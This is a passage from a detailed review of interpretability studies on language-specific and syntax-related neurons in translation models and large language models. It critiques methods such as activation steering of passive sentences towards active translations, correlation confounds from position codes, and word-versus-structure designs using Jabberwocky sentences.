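The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with hᵢ, so the size of the product estimates how much the loss would change if hᵢ dropped to zero. If hᵢ is 2 and the derivative is −0.05, removing the unit would raise the loss by about 0.1. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with hᵢ and that the units act independently.

In each part of each layer, Xie and colleagues labelled the 90 per cent of units with the highest average importance as general and kept them for all language pairs. They assigned each remaining unit to the pairs for which its importance exceeded 70 per cent of its highest importance for any pair. For example, a unit that scored 0.10 for English to Spanish, 0.08 for English to Portuguese and 0.03 for English to Finnish would go to the first two pairs. Further training with this division raised average BLEU from 28.9 to 30.1 over eight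 directions between English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch. Over twelve directions from English, the gain was only 0.3 to 0.4.

Tan and colleagues describe these units as the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, so they are closer to residual dimensions than to feed-forward neurons. This may be one reason the two studies disagree about the encoder, where Xie and colleagues found that the specific units in feed-forward blocks served fewer language pairs in higher layers.

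Xie and colleagues also tested the division by erasing units. Erasing a random half of one pair's specific units greatly reduced that pair's BLEU score and hardly affected other pairs. But they did this after the further training, which had already switched those units off for every pair they were not assigned to. The result shows that the training worked, but it is only weak evidence of which units the original model used for which pair.

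### Languages differ in everything at once

A neuron that fires for German and not for Czech could respond to the letter "ß", the word "der", participles at the end of a clause or the German language tag. All of these occur in German text and not in Czech text, so we can't distinguish them by counting which languages the neuron fires for. Comparing related languages doesn't help much, because they tend to share both words and grammar.

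In at least some models, a language's script has a large effect on which neurons fire for it. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, looked for feed-forward neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 that fire mostly for one or a few of 21 languages. Swedish and Danish shared 290 of these neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Hindi had 781 and Chinese 681, roughly twice as many as Swedish or Danish, and both shared very few of them with languages written in Latin script.

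Two overlaps in Tan and colleagues' data come closest to separating the effects of script, vocabulary and grammar. Arabic and Hebrew use different scripts, so script cannot explain their overlap, but related vocabulary or grammar could. Maltese overlaps with the Romance languages, which suggests that borrowed words matter, although Maltese also shares their alphabet.

### A possible test with Hindi and Urdu

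Hindi and Urdu would make a better comparison. They share most of their grammar, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic script. Formal Hindi also takes many words from Sanskrit where formal Urdu takes them from Persian and Arabic. "She read the book" can be "usne pustak paṛhī" in Hindi and "usne kitāb paṛhī" in Urdu. The two sentences differ only in the word for "book". Both put the verb last, mark the subject with "ne" and give the verb a feminine ending to agree with "book".

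Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar, so a neuron that fires for only one of them is unlikely to track syntax. Researchers could find the set of neurons that fire for each language, using the same sentences in both, and remove every neuron that appears in only one set. The EC30 dataset has Hindi but no Urdu, so they would need a model trained on other data, such as NLLB-200. They should also exclude the language tag positions, since the tags differ even where the grammar is the same.

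Writing the Urdu sentences in Devanagari would separate the effect of script from that of vocabulary. A neuron that fired only for Hindi before the change but fires for both languages after it probably responds to the script. A neuron that still doesn't fire for Urdu would be harder to interpret, because Urdu in Devanagari is rare in training text and the model may split it into unusual tokens.

The test can rule neurons out, but it cannot show that a neuron is syntactic, because the two languages also share thousands of everyday words. It is weakest near the model's input and output, so the middle layers would be a better place to start. The last decoder layers, for example, have to produce tokens in one script, so a neuron there might promote feminine verb endings only in Devanagari. That neuron would have a grammatical role even though it fired only for Hindi.

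### Better output or only another language

Counting how often a neuron fires cannot show whether it affects the output, so several groups have changed the activations of language-specific neurons. Most of this work concerns language models and selects neurons by entropy. Researchers calculate how often each neuron fires for each language, rescale its rates to sum to one, and keep the neurons whose rates are concentrated on a few languages. This method excludes neurons that fire equally for all languages, which the rule of Tan and colleagues would keep.

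Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, point out that this choice of neurons depends on which languages the comparison includes. They also tried a method without this dependence, and it selected largely different neurons. Which neurons count as a model's "Hindi neurons" therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English tasks, then tested them in other languages while replacing the activations of the target language's neurons with fixed values, such as their average for that language. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, using the average changed Llama's accuracy from 70.0 to 70.4 per cent for Urdu and from 80.5 to 79.5 for Vietnamese. It lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy for Hindi from 76.1 to 69.8. Training only the language-specific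 neurons worked no better than training random ones. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the language-specific neurons also contribute to the task itself, and that the fixed values overwrite this contribution.

Gurgurov and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They add the average activation to the current one, which preserves more information about the sentence. To test control over the output language, they asked Llama six simple questions in each language, set that language's neurons to zero and boosted another's. The model answered in the intended language 55 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when they replaced activations. They also report improvements of up to 10 per cent in translation, although the effects across all their tasks were modest or neutral.

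The two results are compatible if the main effect is to switch the output language. A model that sometimes answers in English would translate better as soon as it wrote in the right language, even if its grasp of that language had not improved. Its classification of sentence pairs would improve much less. To test this, researchers could measure the translation gain only on sentences that the model had already translated into the right language.

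*Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) provides stronger evidence for switching. It examines SeamlessM4T v2, an encoder-decoder model that translates and transcribes speech and text. It counts units in attention and normalisation as neurons, as well as those in feed-forward layers. In the decoder, the units most selective for the input language were mainly in attention.

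To find units that represent the input language, Nakai and colleagues had the model translate five languages into English, so that only the input language varied. To find units that control the output language, they had it transcribe speech in each language. Input and output language vary together in transcription, so this selection alone cannot separate the two roles. The evidence for control comes from an intervention in which they set 2,000 of the units found through transcription to their typical values for another language and measured how much of the output changed script.

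The result depended on when the activations were recorded. Units selected at the first output token had almost no effect. With units selected at the eleventh, 96 per cent of the output tokens for Chinese speech were in Latin script when the target was German. The same units had a weaker effect when the model only had to repeat a Chinese text, with 59 per cent of tokens in Latin script. With random units, both figures stayed below 2 per cent. However, in a small manual check of switches between German and Chinese, half of the speech outputs collapsed into repetition.

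A change of script does not show whether the grammar also changed. In one example from Nakai and colleagues, the model outputs Chinese for German speech about complaints over water quality and collapsing bridges. It puts the verb for "hear" at the end, where German has "hören", although Chinese normally puts this verb before its object. But the phrase for "collapse of bridges" follows Chinese order, with the bridges first. The German word order may only reflect the task, because transcription follows the order of the audio. Repeating the intervention on translations from English, and scoring word order separately from vocabulary, would show whether these units switch the grammar or mostly the words.

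## Comparing activations and outputs for active and passive sentences

Two languages differ in both words and grammar, so a cleaner test keeps the language fixed and changes only sentence structure. Patel and colleagues compared an English-German transformer's activations on pairs of English sentences with almost the same words and meaning, such as an active sentence and its passive version. They then shifted the activations for passive sentences towards the averages for active ones to see whether the German translation would become active.

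They found no individual units specific to voice. The shift turned some passive translations into active ones, but only when it covered at least half of the encoder's units. They conclude that the model probably encodes sentence structure across many units. The effect of the shift is good evidence that the encoder carries usable information about voice. The evidence that this information is distributed is weaker, because the correlations behind it could not have detected most kinds of voice-specific units.

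### Building the sentence pairs

Patel and colleagues wrote rules that turn an active English sentence into a passive one. A parser finds sentences with a subject and a direct object. The rules then swap the two, add "by" before the old subject, insert a form of "be" and change the verb to its past participle. For example, "He can't take the book" becomes "The book could not be taken by him".

The researchers applied the rules to the English-German development set of WMT19, a machine translation competition, and got 3,107 pairs. Many of the passives were grammatical but odd. For example, "He took his time" became "His time was taken by him". Two annotators judged which passives were fluent and agreed on 75 per cent of them. The researchers kept 1,169 pairs.

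A second set replaces a clause with a noun phrase, so that "before she arrived" becomes "before her arrival". This is harder to automate, because the program has to find a suitable noun for each verb and sometimes a new preposition. Of 376 such pairs, only 114 passed the filter.

The added words make the passive version two tokens longer on average. The rules also change "can" to "could", "may" to "might" and "shall" to "should", so some pairs differ in tense or certainty. Because every passive contains "by", a unit that responded only to that word would separate the two sets almost perfectly.

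### Four correlations and what they isolate

The main analysis covers 6,144 units, the residual dimensions of all six encoder layers. Because the active and passive versions of a sentence have different numbers of words, Patel and colleagues averaged each unit's values over the words of each sentence. This gives each unit two matching lists of 1,169 averages, one for the active sentences and one for their passive versions.

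Their main measure, ParaCorr, is the Pearson correlation between these lists:

ParaCorr(l, l′) = ρ(active values of unit l, passive values of unit l′)

When l and l′ are the same unit, the correlation is high if the sentences with high values in the active version also have high values in the passive version. Many units had high correlations. This might suggest that they represent the meaning of a sentence whatever its structure, but the two versions also share most of their words and have similar lengths. Three other correlations separate these explanations:

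| Measure | Activations on the active sentences, compared with | What the two inputs share |
|---|---|---|
| ParaCorr | Their passive versions | Meaning, most words, similar length |
| ModelCorr | The same sentences in a model trained from another random start | Everything, but the models have different learned weights |
| PosCorr | Random tokens in sequences of the same length | Positions only |
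| TokenCorr | The same sentences without position codes | Words only |

ModelCorr comes from earlier work on recurrent translation networks, where a high correlation between separately trained models served as a sign that a neuron was important. In the transformer, units with the same number in two separately trained models were often highly correlated, which is unexpected because random initialisation should not give unit 700 the same role in both.

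The position code explains this. The model encodes position with fixed sine and cosine waves, and every copy of the model adds the same wave to the same residual dimension. Some of the waves are so slow that their value only rises over the length of an ordinary sentence. Averaging the values over words removes almost all information about position except sentence length. The average position is 5.5 in a sentence of ten tokens and 15.5 in one of thirty. Their passive versions, with two more tokens each, have averages of 6.5 and 16.5. A unit that tracks position therefore has a high ParaCorr whatever the sentences mean.

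PosCorr confirmed this, because the same pattern appeared with random tokens in place of the words. TokenCorr reproduced most of the rest. Each unit correlated with itself, as in ParaCorr, even though the model had no information about word order. Without order, "Rose likes Josh" and "Josh likes Rose" are the same input, so this similarity reflects the words and not necessarily the sentence's meaning.

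Patel and colleagues also looked inside the first encoder layer. The position pattern was absent from the output of attention, appeared once the model added that output to the residual stream, weakened in the output of the feed-forward layer and returned after the next addition. This fits their view that the residual stream carries the input forward. The correlations between active and passive versions were similar but weaker inside the layers. The researchers examined the feed-forward layer's 1,024 outputs, which are sums over all its neurons, but not the neurons themselves.

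The confound analysis is the strongest part of the study. It shows that a high correlation between a unit's activations on paraphrases is not evidence that the unit represents meaning independently of structure. It also casts doubt on earlier studies that used correlations between transformers without checking whether position explained them.

### Why the correlations could miss a voice unit

Patel and colleagues also conclude that sentence structure is not localised in a specific set of neurons, at least in their analysis. The correlations are poorly suited to show this, because Pearson correlation is unaffected by a constant difference between two lists.

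Suppose a unit has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on three active sentences, and 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3 on their passive versions. Every passive value is above every active one, so the unit distinguishes the two voices perfectly, yet the correlation between its active and passive values is exactly 1. Patel and colleagues take a positive correlation as a sign that a unit is invariant to the change of structure, so they would put this unit at the top of their list of invariant units.

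ParaCorr is better at detecting units that respond to which participant is the subject. For example, a unit might have high values when the grammatical subject is a person. It would be high for "She took the book" and low for "The book was taken by her", but low for "The noise woke her" and high for "She was woken by the noise". Changing the voice would reverse the values, so the correlation between the unit's values for active and passive sentences would be negative. The researchers observed no units with a strong negative correlation, which is some evidence against units of this kind.

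Another test has a similar weakness. Patel and colleagues paired active sentences with unrelated active sentences, so that the members of a pair shared only their structure. The correlations were between −0.17 and 0.20, and the researchers infer that shared voice does not cause strong correlations. But when every sentence in both lists is active, voice never varies and so cannot produce a correlation, and even a unit that tracked voice perfectly would have scored close to zero.

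Chance could explain most of that range. If the test used 1,169 pairs, correlations between unrelated values would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. One layer allows about a million combinations of two units, and the most extreme correlations among them would reach roughly 0.15 in either direction. To make the test informative, the researchers could have mixed active and passive sentences in both lists and matched each sentence with an unrelated one of the same voice. A voice unit's activation would then be high for both sentences in a pair or low for both.

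A simpler measurement is to take each unit's average difference between the passive and active versions and divide it by how much that difference varies from pair to pair. Patel and colleagues had the averages, because their steering method requires them, but they do not report how the differences are distributed over the units. If a few units had much larger differences than the rest, they would be candidates for voice units. The next step would be to test them on passives without "by", such as "The book was taken", and on active sentences that contain the same words, such as "She was waiting by the door".

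### What averaging over words removes

Averaging also makes structural signals harder to find, because it weakens a signal that appears at only one word, and weakens it more in longer sentences. Suppose a unit has the value 3 on the participle of a passive and 0 on every other word. Its average is 0.5 in the six-word sentence "The book was taken by her" but only 0.12 in a sentence of 25 words.

Taking the minimum or maximum value instead of the average gave similar patterns. Patel and colleagues considered two ways to avoid such summaries and rejected both for good reasons. Comparing words at the same position would match "the" in "She took the book" with "was" in "The book was taken by her". Comparing only "took" with "taken" would show a difference between two verb forms, which might not reflect a difference between the sentences as a whole.

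Evidence from a language model suggests that averaging over tokens weakens structural information without erasing it. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared two sets of English sentences, paired so that each sentence had the same sequence of parts of speech as its counterpart but an unrelated meaning. They measured similarity by checking whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have counterparts that are neighbours in the other, on a scale from 0 for unrelated sets to 1 for identical nearest neighbours. When they joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, similarity was above 0.7 in every layer of DeepSeek-V3. When they averaged over tokens instead, similarity was lower in every layer but still above 0.4. Averaging may lose less information about voice than about word order, because "was" and "by" still contribute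 to the average.

### Steering passive sentences towards active translations

In the second half of the study, Patel and colleagues tested whether a difference between the averages affects the output. Let x̄ₚ and x̄ₐ be the lists of average activations for passive and active sentences, over all 6,144 units. To steer a passive sentence towards an active translation, they changed the value x[i] of unit i to

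x̂[i] = x[i] − β(x̄ₚ − x̄ₐ)[i], with β = α / ‖x̄ₚ − x̄ₐ‖

The double bars stand for the length of the vector of differences. Suppose a unit averages 0.30 on passive sentences and 0.10 on active ones, and the whole vector of differences has length 2. With α = 1, the default, β is 0.5 and the unit's value falls by 0.1 in every sentence. Dividing by the length makes shifts for different properties comparable, because the total shift always has length α. Setting α to 5 or more damaged the translations badly, and no value below 5 was consistently better than 1.

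In the best cases, the method changes sentence structure and leaves word choice almost unchanged. The model translated "The scene was described by police as very gruesome" as "Der Tatort wurde von der Polizei als sehr grauenvoll beschrieben". With all encoder units shifted, it produced "Die Polizei beschrieb den Tatort als sehr grauenvoll". Both translations use the same nouns, verb and adjective, but in the second the police are the subject, "Tatort" (crime scene) is the object and takes a different article, and the verb is in second position instead of at the end.

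A native German speaker checked a sample of translations and found successful changes like this one. She also found that when a shift altered a translation without making it active, the translation was no worse. The paper does not report how many translations she checked or what proportion had changed as intended, so it is hard to tell how typical the example is.

Patel and colleagues used BLEU to evaluate the full set. After the shift towards active voice, the translations were more similar to active German references than to passive ones. The opposite shift, from active inputs to passive translations, also worked but had a smaller effect. Shifting noun phrases towards clauses worked too, but when the researchers tried to turn clauses into noun phrases, the output stayed closer to the clause references. They suggest that the small dataset, a preference for clauses in the training text or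 the lack of a natural German noun phrase could explain this failure.

The references are a weak point. Patel and colleagues had no human translations of both versions, so they translated each English version with Google Translate and assumed that it would preserve the structure. One of their own examples shows that it did not always do so. For the sentence pair with "after it occurred" and "after its occurrence", Google translated both endings with the same German noun phrase, "nach ihrem Auftreten", but made the main clause active in one translation and passive in the other. A higher score against one of these references would mostly reflect a change of voice, although the test was supposed to measure a change from clause to noun phrase.

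### How many sentences changed voice

To measure voice directly, Patel and colleagues used a parser to detect German passives. They counted a sentence as passive if its main verb was a form of "werden" with a participle attached. When they steered passive inputs towards active translations, the share of detected passives fell, which agrees with the BLEU scores.

But the detector found a passive in only 437 of the 1,169 unmodified translations of passive sentences (37.38 per cent). Some of the others may have been active, but the rule would also normally miss passives with a modal verb, such as "Das Buch konnte nicht genommen werden", because the parser treats "konnte" as the main verb. *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023) reports an English passive detector that used parser labels for passive subjects and auxiliaries, so it did not depend on the main verb. It made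 no errors in 1,000 hand-checked sentences. A similar hand check of the German translations would have shown how many passives the detector missed.

The rule causes another problem when a sentence changes from one kind of passive to another. German distinguishes "Die Tür wird geschlossen" (someone is closing the door) from "Die Tür ist geschlossen" (the door is closed). The native speaker noticed that some translations had switched between the two. The detector counts only the form with "werden" as passive, so it would count a switch to the form with "ist" as a successful move away from the passive, although the sentence had not become active.

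In an earlier version of the paper, Patel and colleagues conceded that the fall in detected passives may seem small, and attributed this to the detector's limited recall. The clearest figure comes from a test in which they used averages from the original pairs to steer 552 new active sentences, taken from the WMT19 test set, towards the passive. The share of detected passives rose by at most 0.6 per cent, which is about three sentences if that means percentage points. Even if the detector finds only 37 per cent of passives, the true number would be around nine.

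This was the harder direction, and many active sentences have no natural passive. Still, nine of 552 is a very small effect. The method can change the structure of some sentences, but it does not reliably control voice.

### What the steering vector contains

Patel and colleagues replaced the active averages in the formula with random values, repeated this 100 times and got much worse results. This suggests that the successful changes depended on the direction of the shift, not just on disturbing the model.

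However, the size of the random shifts is uncertain. The printed formula for them uses the original β, which depends on the distance between the passive and active averages. Those averages come from nearly identical sentences and are probably close together, so a random point is likely to be much further away. Unless the researchers recalculated β, the random shifts were probably larger, and that alone would have damaged the output more. A fairer comparison would use the difference between the averages of two arbitrary groups of sentences, scaled to the same length.

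Even with a perfect control, the steering vector would contain more than voice. The passive sentences are longer and always contain "by" and a form of "be", so subtracting the passive average and adding the active one removes some of the typical contribution of these words and makes the representation resemble that of a slightly shorter sentence. The decoder may produce an active translation because the source representation no longer has the usual signs of "was" and "by". The structure of the German sentence would then have changed because of individual words in the source.

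Researchers could test this with a vector from better matched sentences, calculating the passive average from sentences without "by" and the active average from sentences with "was", as in "She was taking the book". If the new vector still turned passives into actives, those words would be a less likely explanation.

Patel and colleagues also shifted all six encoder layers together, so the result doesn't show which layers matter for voice. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the same method, a difference of averages scaled to unit length, at a single layer of a language model. Steering the translation encoder one layer at a time could show whether the effect depends on the first layers, whose activations still resemble the input words, or on later ones.

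### Why the most correlated units steer best

Patel and colleagues ranked the units by ParaCorr and shifted them in growing numbers, starting from either end of the ranking. Starting with the most correlated units brought the translations closer to the active references and left fewer detected passives than starting with the least correlated. The researchers had expected the reverse, because the least correlated units seemed most sensitive to structure.

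The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the most correlated units matter more for translation in general, so changing them also affects voice. When the researchers translated 552 held-out sentences with some units set to zero, zeroing the top-ranked units lowered BLEU more than zeroing the bottom-ranked ones.

The other explanation is that units have overlapping roles. Many of the units with the highest ParaCorr also had the highest PosCorr or TokenCorr, so they also carry information about positions or words. Changing a sentence from passive to active requires swapping the subject and the object, and units that carry position information could plausibly help with that.

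Patel and colleagues checked this by calculating the averages from active and passive sentences that were not versions of each other, using 100 random splits of the data. The top-ranked units lost their advantage. This agrees with their explanation, but they warn that the results were noisy. The unrelated sentences also differ in topic, so the steering vector mixes voice with accidental differences in content.

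A third possible explanation is that the top-ranked units have larger differences between their passive and active averages. ParaCorr doesn't measure this difference, but the method moves each unit in proportion to it, so shifting those units would account for more of the total shift. Units that carry word identity may well have larger differences, because "by" and "was" appear in every passive and should move their averages consistently in one direction. Ranking units by the size of the difference would test this directly and might identify a much smaller set that is enough to change the voice.

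### Whether structure is distributed

The conclusion that structure is distributed also relies on two results about subsets of units. Patel and colleagues had to shift at least half of the units to get the full effect, and random subsets worked about as well as subsets from the top of the ParaCorr ranking.

The first result is harder to interpret because shifting fewer units also makes the shift weaker. The formula scales the shift by the length of the whole difference vector, even when only some of the units are shifted. If the differences were spread evenly, a random half of the units would give a shift 0.71 times as long as the full one, and a random tenth only 0.32 times. Small subsets may therefore have failed because the shift was too weak, rather than because the information was elsewhere. The researchers tried larger values of α and found none that was consistently better, which makes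 this less likely to be the whole explanation. They do not report comparing small and large subsets with shifts of equal length.

The success of random subsets shows that ParaCorr is a poor guide to which units carry voice, but another ranking might still find a small, effective set. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) reports that changing only the neuron that best predicted tense in a recurrent translation model switched the translation from past to present in 67 per cent of cases, and from present to past in 49 per cent. Controlling voice may well require changing more units, however, because voice affects the whole clause, whereas tense often depends on the form of one verb.

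Patel and colleagues point out that a failed intervention of this kind is hard to interpret, because they changed activations linearly in a nonlinear network. A unit might affect voice only above some threshold, or only in combination with other units.

A few feed-forward neurons could be responsible for voice even if it is spread over many residual dimensions, since each neuron can write to every dimension. Reversing such a neuron's effect would require shifting most of the dimensions, as Patel and colleagues did. Their result is therefore compatible with specialised feed-forward neurons but is not evidence for them.

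Patel and colleagues also examined only the encoder, which represents the English source. When the shift succeeds, the decoder may be translating normally from a source that now looks active. The units that put "wurde" after the subject or move a participle to the end of a German clause would be in the decoder.

### The missing comparison with word choice

Patel and colleagues did not run the same experiment on word choice, so their results cannot show that structure is more distributed than vocabulary. A direct comparison could use pairs such as "She took the book" and "She grabbed the book", which differ only in the verb. If the researchers could change the German verb by shifting a few dozen units but needed to shift thousands to change the voice, they would have evidence that the two tasks differ. If both changes required shifting half the encoder's units, wide distribution would be a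 general property of residual dimensions.

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) has separate contrasts for vocabulary and syntax. It includes one instruction to rewrite a text in a different vocabulary or register, and another to switch between long, complex sentences and short, simple ones. Both require the meaning to stay the same, but a vocabulary rewrite may also change the sentence structure, and vice versa. The pairs from Patel and colleagues are much better controlled in this respect.

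It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond this model. Patel and colleagues tested one architecture and one language pair, and English and German form the passive similarly, with an auxiliary and a participle. The study seems to have had little follow-up. The Hebrew University's record for it lists three citations in Scopus, a database of research literature.

*Spectral Archaeology* (2026) uses a related design on a larger scale. It tests twelve language models on 200 active-passive pairs in each of ten languages, including German. The pairs are matched for length in tokens, which removes one of the main confounds in the translation study. But the paper compares the two voices using a single spectral measure per layer and does not examine individual units, so it is not a replication of that study.

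## Varying words and structure separately in language models

Patel and colleagues left out the comparison with words, but a design used in neuroscience allows it. The design combines real or invented words with grammatical or scrambled order, which gives four kinds of text. An analyst can run a language model on all four and calculate how much a neuron's activation depends on the words, on the structure and on the combination of the two.

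### Sentences, word lists and invented words

Linguists call grammatical sentences with invented words Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. *Testing the unitary theory of language lateralization using functional transcranial Doppler sonography*, a study of blood flow in the brain, gives the example "The tarben yipped a lev near the kruss". The other three strings in this table match it word for word:

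| | Grammatical order | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | Sentence: The sailor dropped a cup near the door | Word list: cup the near door dropped a the sailor |
| Invented words | Jabberwocky sentence: The tarben yipped a lev near the kruss | Nonword list: lev the near kruss yipped a the tarben |

The invented words replace only nouns and verbs. All four strings keep "the", "a", "near" and the ending "-ed", so a neuron that simply fires on "the" should respond about equally to all of them.

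Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 2.0 on sentences, 1.8 on word lists, 0.4 on Jabberwocky sentences and 0.3 on nonword lists (invented numbers). The word effect is the average for real words minus the average for invented ones:

(2.0 + 1.8)/2 − (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 1.55

The structure effect is the average for grammatical order minus the average for scrambled order:

(2.0 + 0.4)/2 − (1.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15

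The interaction is the difference that order makes to real words minus the difference it makes to invented ones:

(2.0 − 1.8) − (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.10

This neuron responds to real words and is almost indifferent to their order.

A neuron with activations of 2.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 fires strongly only when real words form a sentence. In a scrambled list, it responds equally to real and invented words, and grammatical order adds only 0.1 when the words are invented. Its word effect is 0.80 and its structure effect is 0.90, but the interaction is larger, at 1.60, so neither "word neuron" nor "structure neuron" describes it. It may respond to what the whole sentence means, for example that somebody dropped something, which neither a word list nor a Jabberwocky sentence conveys.

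A large interaction can also come from the neuron's non-linearity. Suppose real words add 2 to a neuron's input, grammatical order also adds 2, and a constant −2 is added for every text. The inputs for the four kinds of text are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the interaction is 0. The ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the activations are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction becomes 2. An analyst should therefore calculate the three effects both before and after the non-linearity.

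The two invented neurons behave very differently, but the difference between sentences and nonword lists is 1.7 for both. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used this contrast to find units in language models that respond to language. The method is reasonable for that purpose, but it changes words and structure together, so it cannot show which of the two a unit responds to.

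### What the design has shown in the brain

The two-condition contrast comes from brain research. Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* that researchers first used all four conditions to look for separate word and structure regions, then simplified the test to two conditions after several studies found none.

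Shain and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion. Participants read 12-word strings of real or invented words, made of connected chunks that ranged from single words to a whole sentence. An influential earlier study had reported brain regions that responded to longer chunks equally strongly whether the words were real or invented, which suggested that these regions process structure alone. Shain and colleagues found no such region. Every language region responded more strongly to real words, and in all but one, longer chunks increased activity more when the words were real.

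However, a brain region contains a huge number of cells, and averaging activity across the region can hide specialised ones. *Syntactic and semantic specialization in 9- to 10-year-old children* cites recordings from inside the skull in which neighbouring sites responded to real words or to phrase structure, but not both. Averaging over a transformer layer instead of examining its neurons can similarly hide specialised neurons.

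### Applying the design to a language model

A language model's vocabulary is unlikely to contain an invented word such as "tarben", so the tokenizer splits it into several tokens, and the Jabberwocky sentence becomes longer than the real one. Length and position then vary with the word condition, much as they did with voice in the English-German encoder. Matching the number of tokens would help, for example by choosing real words that the tokenizer also splits.

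In *From Language to Language-ish*, Hashemzadeh, Kaufeld and colleagues (2020) tested a recurrent model, an older design than the transformer, on Dutch sentences. They replaced "Lange mannen bouwen huisjes" ("Tall men build houses") with "Lalve wanzen botren raasjes" and measured how well the model predicted the real next word. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, was 318 after real words, 325 after invented ones and 1,008 on word lists. The model may have relied mostly on structure, but it read the invented words letter by letter and may also have recovered something from their spelling, since "Lalve" and "Lange" share letters.

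The structure effect is ambiguous too, because scrambling a sentence disrupts its grammar and also breaks up familiar sequences such as "near the". Shain and colleagues found that longer chunks produced more activity even when they did not form a complete phrase, as in "over the floodlit". A neuron with a large structure effect might therefore respond only to common word pairs.

*Lists with and without Syntax* (Law and Pylkkänen, 2021) placed the same three nouns in a sentence, "The eccentric man hoarded lamps, dolls, guitars", and in a longer list, "forks, pen, toilet, rodeo, lamps, dolls, guitars". Brain activity was higher in the sentence, about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. An analyst could make the same comparison with neurons by measuring activations at "dolls", which is the sixth word in both strings and has the same words next to it. Only the first string makes "dolls"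 part of a sentence, although "hoarded" also gives that string a topic.

Researchers have used Jabberwocky sentences to test probes, and *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) used them to test ablated neurons. Even a perfect two-by-two design would miss most neurons for word choice, because it compares real words in general with invented ones. Suppose a neuron fires with strength 5 on "cup" and never on anything else. If "cup" makes up one word in a hundred, the neuron averages 0.05 on both sentences and lists of real words, and 0 on invented ones, so its word effect is almost zero.

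### Subtracting structure or meaning from a sentence

Acevedo and colleagues separated structure from meaning without using invented words. They took about 2,000 English sentences of at most ten words and worked with whole sentence vectors in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model.

The syntactic centroid of a sentence is the average of the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. For "We must carefully observe the rules", these include "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". Their meanings are unrelated and should roughly cancel out, so the average should mainly contain their shared structure. The semantic centroid is the average of the vectors of the original sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which share its meaning but not its words.

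To remove a centroid c from a sentence vector x, the researchers subtracted the part of x that points in the direction of c:

x − (x·c / c·c)c

If x is (3, 4) and c is (2, 0), then x·c is 6 and c·c is 4. The formula subtracts 1.5 times (2, 0) from x, which leaves (0, 4), a vector with no component in the direction of c.

Removing the syntactic centroid eliminated much of the similarity between sentences with the same structure. Removing the semantic centroid greatly reduced the similarity between sentences and their English paraphrases, such as "The rules must be followed with care". As a control, the researchers removed centroids that belonged to other sentences, which usually had a smaller effect. But when they joined the token vectors end to end, removing mismatched syntactic centroids had an unexpectedly strong effect in the middle layers, which they do not explain.

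Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, rose in the middle of the network and fell again in the last layer, whereas similarity between sentences with the same structure was high throughout. This fits the idea that the model gradually builds a sentence's meaning from its words. However, the early similarity between sentences with the same structure may simply come from shared words in the same positions. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" both have "We" in first place and "the" in fifth, so their vectors would resemble each other even if the model had not analysed the grammar. Sentences with the same structure but no function words in common would be a stricter test.

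Acevedo and colleagues found that removing the semantic centroid from sentences with the same structure hardly changed how similar the sentences were. Removing the syntactic centroid from paraphrases lowered their similarity, but much less than removing the semantic centroid did. The researchers conclude that structure is easier to isolate than meaning, because removing structure may also remove information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

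A second test in the same paper complicates this asymmetry. The researchers trained a classifier to identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and separately checked how often a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three most similar ones. These are the results for the best layer in each case:

| Removed from the sentence | Structure identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
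| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Syntactic centroid | 10% | 90% |

In this test, removing structure made paraphrases slightly easier to find. The two results may differ because the first test measures similarity by comparing neighbours. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases and may have reworded sentences with the same structure in similar ways. If so, some of the similarity between the two sets came from structure, and removing it would lower the first test's score without damaging meaning. It would also improve the search by making a sentence less similar to wrong paraphrases that share its structure.

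The results concern directions in whole vectors, not neurons. A feed-forward neuron's output weights can point partly along the syntactic centroid and partly along the semantic one, so that the neuron adds to both whenever it fires. Calculating each neuron's contribution in both directions would show how common this is. Qwen2-7B would be a practical model to start with, because it is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and Acevedo and colleagues found the same general pattern in it. The two centroids account for at most about 40 per cent of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the middle layers, so they leave out much of what the model represents.

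Sentence meaning is also much broader than lexical choice. It includes who did what to whom, and it stays the same when a translator replaces "Haus" with "Gebäude". Averaging over six languages removes most information about individual words, so the semantic centroid cannot show how a model chooses between two words for the same thing.

### When a repeated word looks like a shared role

To study individual words, researchers have to vary which real word a text contains. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, did this for feed-forward neurons in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus with hand-labelled word meanings, and compared neuron activations at the target word in pairs of sentences. For "The bank approved the loan", the four conditions would look like this:

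| What the target words share | Second sentence |
|---|---|
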